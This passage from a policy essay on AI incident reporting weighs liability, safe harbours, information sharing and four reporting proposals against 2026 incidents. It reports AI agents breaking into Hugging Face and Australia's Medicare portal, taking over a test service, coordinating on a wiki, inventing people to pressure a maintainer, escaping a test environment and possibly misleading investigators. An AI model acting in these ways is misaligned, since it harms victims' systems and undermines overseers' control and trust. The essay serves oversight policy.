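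Some safeguards depend less on trust. A developer could send details of a flaw straight to the software's maker, so that no agency could hold them back. It could send the short capability notice to a civilian tester and a cyber defence agency at the same time. A law could also require the recipient to warn defenders by a set deadline unless a named official signs a written reason for waiting.

Developers have another reason to be wary of military recipients. Faegre Drinker reports that a federal court ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The company had insisted on safeguards against the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. The judge suspended the ruling for seven days to let the government appeal. The official now designing the federal incident-reporting process works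 at the Pentagon. A company might reasonably hesitate to give a department evidence that its model is dangerous when that department recently tried to punish it.

### Who else should see a report?

The victim should hear first, but neither the victim nor other defenders need the full report. Hersman suggests "tear lines" for classified reports, which separate the less sensitive part so that it can be shared on its own. In the mail-server example, the secret part would contain the model's name and the transcripts. Companies might receive the rest, with a warning to expect more attacks on mail servers within months and advice to install updates faster.

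Allied governments need some of this information too, because agents can operate across borders. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn from reports to the AI Office. Hersman thinks a joint centre with allies would take too long to negotiate, and prefers to build on existing links, such as the one between NIST's AI centre and the UK's AI Security Institute. Export controls would limit what those partners could exchange.

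Public reports let people outside government agencies ask questions about an incident. Arnold and Llerena note that academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked useful ones within days of the Hugging Face attack. They accept that publication can leak trade secrets or help attackers. Those risks usually shrink once the victim has fixed the flaw, so a delayed public summary seems better than permanent secrecy.

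### Sharing between rivals

Other developers may be running the same kind of test with the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a private channel for such warnings. The Forum's slides for a workshop in May, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three kinds of information that members share:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
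- threats, such as attempts to get unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking.

An agent that breaks into another company on its own doesn't fit neatly into any of these. The Forum also has no role in mandatory incident reporting, so a government can't rely on the channel to learn about break-ins. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used the channel to warn anyone about the message board its staff saw in May.

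According to the slides, information-sharing rules should not accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. If telling a rival about a jailbreak started a 72-hour reporting deadline, company lawyers would probably advise silence. But a blanket exemption for shared information would let companies discuss a serious incident for weeks without the victim knowing. The duty could instead depend only on the incident, so that telling a rival would neither start the deadline nor pause it.

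Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors that exchange information may be coordinating their business decisions. The risk is low when they share an attack method, and Hersman cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as a precedent for well-designed sharing. Capability reports are riskier, because a developer that tells another its next model will be far better at hacking reveals something about a future product. If both then delay their releases, customers might suspect an agreement. Hersman proposes that companies send data to the centre, which would combine it and remove names. That would help with jailbreaks, but it would rarely hide who had built an unusually capable new model.

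Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). It could hire experts faster than a government and make its members' reports comparable. But it would need an outside supervisor, because its members would all benefit from a narrow definition of an incident.

### What American law protects

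A safe harbour can protect the report, the event it describes, or both. The 2015 Act mostly protects the report. A company that follows the Act's rules when sharing technical signs of an attack is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, and the information stays out of public records. The Act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange these details for defence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) adds that the Act protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

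The badly formed address that attacks a mail server would probably qualify for this protection. A notice that the hypothetical model Heron exploited 20 of 40 flaws probably wouldn't, because it describes a model's ability rather than a particular attack or flaw. The Act also doesn't excuse a company for a break-in by its own agents just because the company shared the details.

In early December 2026, the Act remained in force only through a stopgap law that ran until 11 December, and banks and utilities wanted Congress to extend it through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, would not agree to a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 8 December,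 House leaders proposed another short extension. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) notes that the Act had already lapsed several times in two years. Information that companies share before a lapse stays protected, but the repeated lapses make it hard to build a permanent reporting channel on the Act.

At a closed meeting on 12 November, Super Intelligence Force officials went further, advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report them. They said that existing standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) relies on one unnamed official for this account. Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, describes a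 discussion about protecting critical infrastructure providers that report attacks. It is therefore unclear whether the leniency would cover a developer whose own agent attacked somebody, or mainly infrastructure providers that were attacked, such as power companies.

The advice was a sharp change. A month earlier, the same task force had called disclosure a national security obligation, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. This advice to federal agencies is also weaker than a statute, because it can't stop a victim from suing and doesn't bind states.

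### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days after that meeting, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict control. The state is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it doesn't have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident.

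The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. If these figures are roughly right, compulsory questions revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure, though public accounts don't explain how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

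Other developers may conclude from California's suit against OpenAI that it is safer to keep quiet about similar incidents. OpenAI's August report described several of the missed warnings that now matter in the case. Arnold and Llerena had pointed out in July that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't cooperate. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That response doesn't address the charge that OpenAI was careless.

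The fines could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

### Would immunity make developers careless?

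ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability a stick, which deters harm and compensates victims, and immunity a carrot, which encourages companies to be open. Granting more immunity leaves less liability, and liability is already limited. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American anti-hacking law punishes intentional access, and a company whose agent broke into a system without being told to may not have intended that access.

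Suppose a break-in costs its victims $100 million, and a developer that stays silent has a 50% chance of being caught. A developer that reports pays $100 million, while one that stays silent expects to pay $50 million. A legislature could remove this incentive to stay silent by halving the liability of developers that report. Alternatively, it could fine developers $100 million for concealment, which would raise the expected cost of silence to half of $200 million, the same as the cost of reporting.

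Either change would make reporting cost a developer no more than staying silent, but they affect safety differently. Suppose a more secure test environment costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%. If a developer expects a break-in to cost it $100 million, the environment reduces its expected loss by $8 million, which is more than the purchase price. If it expects to pay only $50 million, the reduction is $4 million, which is less than the price. Halving liability would therefore get the developer to report a break-in but remove its financial reason to buy the safer environment, and full immunity would reduce that incentive further.

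Real companies also worry about their reputations and customers, so the effect may be weaker than this. It is still a reason to protect the report while leaving victims free to sue over the damage. Broader protection is easiest to justify for near misses, because nobody loses compensation. Aviation's immunity works roughly this way, since it excludes accidents and crimes. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports, which seems wise when nobody knows how developers would respond.

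The fine needed to deter concealment falls as the chance of discovery rises. By the same calculation, a fine of about $11 million would be enough if that chance were 90%. California's maximum fine for failing to report is only $1 million.

### How would anyone find out about a silent developer?

Victims can disclose a break-in if they notice it, as Hugging Face did. But Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent had attacked it, not whose agent it was. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Without these, a victim may never learn which developer to complain to.

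Employees know more about incidents than victims do. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for warning the Attorney General or federal authorities, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the Act, or that a catastrophic risk created a specific and substantial danger. An employee who reported an ordinary break-in that injured nobody might meet neither condition. The EU's protection may be more useful, because its whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

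In autumn 2026 two developers also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

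Evaluators embedded at an AI developer could notice what the company overlooks or would rather not mention, and their presence makes concealment riskier. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. But bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be there, while a developer chooses its embedded evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. Victims also need to be told directly, rather than through a report published months later. A law could let embedded evaluators notify victims and authorities themselves, and protect the evaluators from losing access for doing so.

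None of this applies to attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. They want independent incident reporting for this reason. In such cases, a victim or an outside researcher would probably have to make the first report.

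## Which proposed rules would have caught the 2026 incidents?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover episodes like the German wiki. He thinks expanding those laws would be more durable than relying on companies to volunteer information. Deciding how far to expand them is hard, because a rule that catches every warning sign might also produce thousands of false alarms.

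### Four proposals

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers and companies that chose to speak. Kara recommends that lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
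- require independent investigations of the serious ones;
- make it easier to trace agents to their developers;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours for early and candid reports;
- make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry hears the lessons.

Only the first two change what a developer must report. The others mostly concern what happens afterwards. Kara finds the EU's rules lacking there too, since they don't require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

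Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that agents in company tests seriously endanger outsiders. They then hear of an event that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should rise to about 53%, so they would want to know about the event. If the event were only 1.05 times as likely, their estimate would stay at about 10%.

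Under this test, good candidates for reporting include surprises, signs of advanced skill in fields such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena think the law can cover many events as long as each report is short, and can save its narrower categories for more demanding disclosures. They also want to let an agency revise the list, since officials will learn less from some kinds of event once those are well understood.

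Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

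According to Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), which summarises the proposal, this definition should avoid both missed threats and unnecessary alarms. It is also meant to be quick to apply, because attackers can do more harm while a company works out whether a complicated definition covers them.

OpenAI's proposals are narrower. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026 the company asked California to make developers monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, then set out OpenAI's position that a developer should have to promptly notify victims in writing if its model, during development or evaluation, circumvented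 their security controls without permission and "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but was still working out which ones.

Some critics suspect OpenAI of commercial motives. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that OpenAI's request to California might help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. Stanciuc notes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. This objection seems stronger against OpenAI's call for mandatory pre-release evaluations than against a written notice to a victim, which costs very little. Lehane would also exempt small developers.

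### The proposals applied to four incidents

The table relies on assumptions about details that a legislature would have to settle. It is based on California adopting GovAI's changes and keeping its 15-day deadline, and on Arnold and Llerena's reports being due at the end of each quarter. A near miss here means any event that could have caused real-world harm but didn't, the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). OpenAI's "prompt" notice has no fixed deadline and goes to the victim instead of a government.

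| Incident | GovAI | Arnold and Llerena | Ortega | Lehane, for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably, by 4 August. It could have done much more harm | Yes, by 30 September. It showed a serious security failure | Probably, by 21 July. One of the models was on sale | Yes, promptly. Agents took private data |
| Break-in at Australia's Medicare portal | Probably, by 27 August. The agent reached a health system's data | Yes, by 30 September. The agent was not taking a hacking test | Unclear, by 13 August if so. It depends on whether the model was on sale | Probably, promptly. The agent retrieved non-public data |
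| German wiki | Unclear. It is hard to say what harm could have followed | Yes, in the next report. The agents' coordination was unexpected | Unclear. It depends on the model and the claims in its case | Probably not. The agents posted messages and stole nothing |
| Malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | Probably, by 19 August at the latest. Only a maintainer's refusal stopped it | Yes, by 30 September. The agent invented people to apply pressure | Unclear. It depends on Mythos 5's release status and the claims in its case | No. The attempt failed |

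Whether GovAI's near-miss recommendation would have caught these incidents depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. If California added near misses to its existing definition, a developer might have to report only events that nearly caused an injury or a catastrophe. The Medicare break-in might not qualify, since it involved a statistics portal rather than the systems doctors use. The recommendation would work much better if lawmakers also broadened the definition, perhaps by borrowing the federal agencies' definition of a control incident.

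Ortega's proposal covers publicly released models, although Ortega notes that a company could in principle write a case for an internal model too. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would already have needed a case for it. The Medicare agent was internal, so its model would have needed a case only if it was also available to customers.

The wording of the case also matters. If OpenAI had claimed that Sol was incapable of a serious cyberattack, the Hugging Face break-in would plainly have weakened the claim. If it had claimed only that Sol's safeguards prevented such attacks, it could have replied that the safeguards were off during the test. A claim that Sol would stay under its developer's control would have been harder to defend. Companies could reduce what they have to report by making fewer and vaguer claims, so an agency would probably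 have to prescribe some of the claims. Ortega leaves the question of which threats a case should cover to further research.

Arnold and Llerena's test covers all four incidents, but their quarterly reporting would have been too slow to help Australia. Even OpenAI's late email about the Medicare breach arrived almost three weeks before a quarterly report would have been due. Their proposal is mainly a way for governments to learn about risk, and it would need a separate, much faster duty to tell victims. Lehane proposes a duty to notify victims promptly but doesn't define "prompt" in days. A deadline of 72 hours from noticing the breach would have required notice to Australia by 15 August.

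OpenAI's wording also excludes some important warnings. It doesn't cover the wiki incident, which The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out is also neither a security breach nor serious harm, the categories for which the EU's code sets deadlines. Even if OpenAI's wording did cover the incident, a notice might have gone unread, because SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's wording would probably also exclude the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted, since Hoefer describes no break-in.

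OpenAI has since published a voluntary framework that might cover such cases. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI将向美国政府提议设立AI安全报告机制* reports that the framework sorts cases into those ready for disclosure, those needing a small investigation and those needing a large one. The first six reports covered behaviour ranging from hiding mistakes to uploading files without a user's permission. If staff disagree about a disclosure, it goes to OpenAI's safety advisory group and then to the company's leaders. This is a weak safeguard because those leaders had kept quiet about the wiki.

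### Would any of them have given a warning before the attack?

GovAI's proposal would probably have required OpenAI to report the agents' takeover of its internal service, discovered on 5 July, but California's 15-day deadline would still have fallen after the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena would count the takeover as a security failure, and it would have appeared in a quarterly report on 30 September. OpenAI's proposed notice would not have applied, because the agents had got past OpenAI's own controls rather than another organisation's.

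Ortega's proposed 24-hour deadline would have produced a report by 6 July, if the rule covered internal models and the case contained a relevant claim. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. An agency with the emergency powers Ortega proposes could have asked it to wait, though officials might not have understood the danger any better than OpenAI's leaders did. A broad definition would have made little difference to Hugging Face unless the rule also set a deadline of a few days.

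### An event that nobody needs to hear about

Broad definitions and short deadlines are burdensome if they cover trivial events. For example, suppose a coding agent in a test requests a software library from an internet address and the firewall blocks the request. The agent then uses a copy on its own machine and doesn't try the address again.

OpenAI's proposal would not require a report, since nothing happened to anyone else's systems. Arnold and Llerena's test would also exclude the event, because officials would learn almost nothing new from it. Whether GovAI's proposal would require a report depends on how a lawyer interpreted the words "could have". If the firewall had failed, the agent would have reached the internet and might then have done something harmful, so a cautious company that faced fines might report the event.

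Under Ortega's proposal, whether a developer must report a blocked request could depend on one sentence in its case. If the developer claimed that its agents never try to leave a test environment, every blocked request would weaken that claim and require notice within 24 hours. No notice would be required if it had claimed that its firewall stops such requests, because the block would support the claim.

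Suppose five developers each run 10 million agent tasks a year and one task in 1,000 includes a blocked request. A rule that required a report for each of those tasks would produce 50,000 reports a year. Each of the 15 staff at the clearing house proposed in 2024 would have to read about 13 reports every working day, nearly all of them worthless.

The number of requests might still be informative. If the share of tasks that included one rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50 when a company introduced a new model, an official should probably ask why. Developers could send a monthly count and write individual reports only about agents that kept looking for another way out after a control had stopped them. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that laws could let companies combine reports and remove identifying details. A count would take much less work than thousands of notices, though companies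 would have to agree on what to count.

Some of this detail may have to wait for regulations, but leaving all of it to regulators is risky. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework and warned that the term "critical safety incident" is unenforceable until someone defines it precisely. It compared the problem to the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

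### Models that no developer is watching

The four proposals mostly put the duty to report on a frontier developer, which must first know about the incident. That works poorly for open-weight models. Tech Policy Press describes a case in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment without breaking into anyone else's systems, according to cybersecurity researchers. Moonshot might never have learned of the escape if the researchers hadn't disclosed it. The University of Toronto's self-spreading worm also ran on publicly available models.

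Matias and Zhang's memo responds to New York's law, which they consider an important step but too narrow. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Developers had designed about half of the downloaded agents for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on training compute can't account for these agents. They would instead consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and would extend reporting requirements to everyone who supplies or runs it.

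This would also help with small developers, whom Lehane would exempt and Ortega's focus on frontier models leaves out. Suppose a hospital gave tools to Heron, the small hypothetical hacking model, and Heron broke into a supplier's mail server. None of the four proposals would require Heron's developer or the hospital to report it. Exempting small companies from long risk assessments makes sense because the assessments can be expensive. It is harder to justify exempting them from sending a victim a short notice about a break-in. A law could require that notice from anyone whose agent entered someone else's system without permission.

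Such a duty would be hard to enforce against a hobbyist, who may not keep logs or know the law exists, but easier to enforce against an outside testing laboratory, which has logs and security staff. The law could require the laboratory to tell the victim and the developer as soon as it notices a break-in, and the developer to report on the model's behaviour. It would need to specify who must act first, or each might assume the other had already acted.

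The rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. A regulator can fine a foreign company that has customers or offices in its territory, but it has little power over one that only publishes a model for others to download. A government could negotiate with the developer's home country, and Lehane wants compatible international standards. Agreement would probably take years, and some governments may prefer not to share reports about their companies' models.

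### Could hosts, cloud providers and victims report instead?

Companies that run models for other people are the most obvious substitute. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls on governments to require these companies, developers, businesses that build on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. That duty doesn't include reporting incidents, but lawmakers could require the same groups to do that too. A company that hosts Kimi K3, for example, might notice a customer sending the model thousands of requests to attack mail servers.

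Cloud providers that rent out computers usually know less about what their customers are doing. In a 2023 paper for GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government ensure these providers check who their customers are. Identity checks would help investigators trace an attack afterwards, including one that used a foreign model on rented American machines. They would not necessarily reveal the attack, and asking providers to inspect customers' work would raise serious privacy concerns. Many ordinary customers also run security tests that look like attacks. Providers see nothing if a criminal runs a small model on a home computer.

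Victims are then the main source of information, because attackers won't report themselves. Laws such as NIS2 already require some victims to report serious cyber incidents, whatever the cause, but victims often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Hugging Face had an unusually strong clue because the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Incident forms could include questions about speed and automation, so that officials could look for patterns without expecting victims such as hospitals to identify the model.

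Victims and bystanders also need somewhere convenient to report. Ortega notes that customers and companies building on a model may need their own way to do so. Matias and Zhang recommend systems that make reporting easier and standards for recording conflicts of interest, because New York's law gives some people reasons to avoid reporting. They warn that the reports will be unreliable until there are standards for describing and analysing AI incidents. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Better forms would not solve that problem, so a victim's own server logs may be better evidence than the agent's account of what it did, provided that the agent could not alter them.
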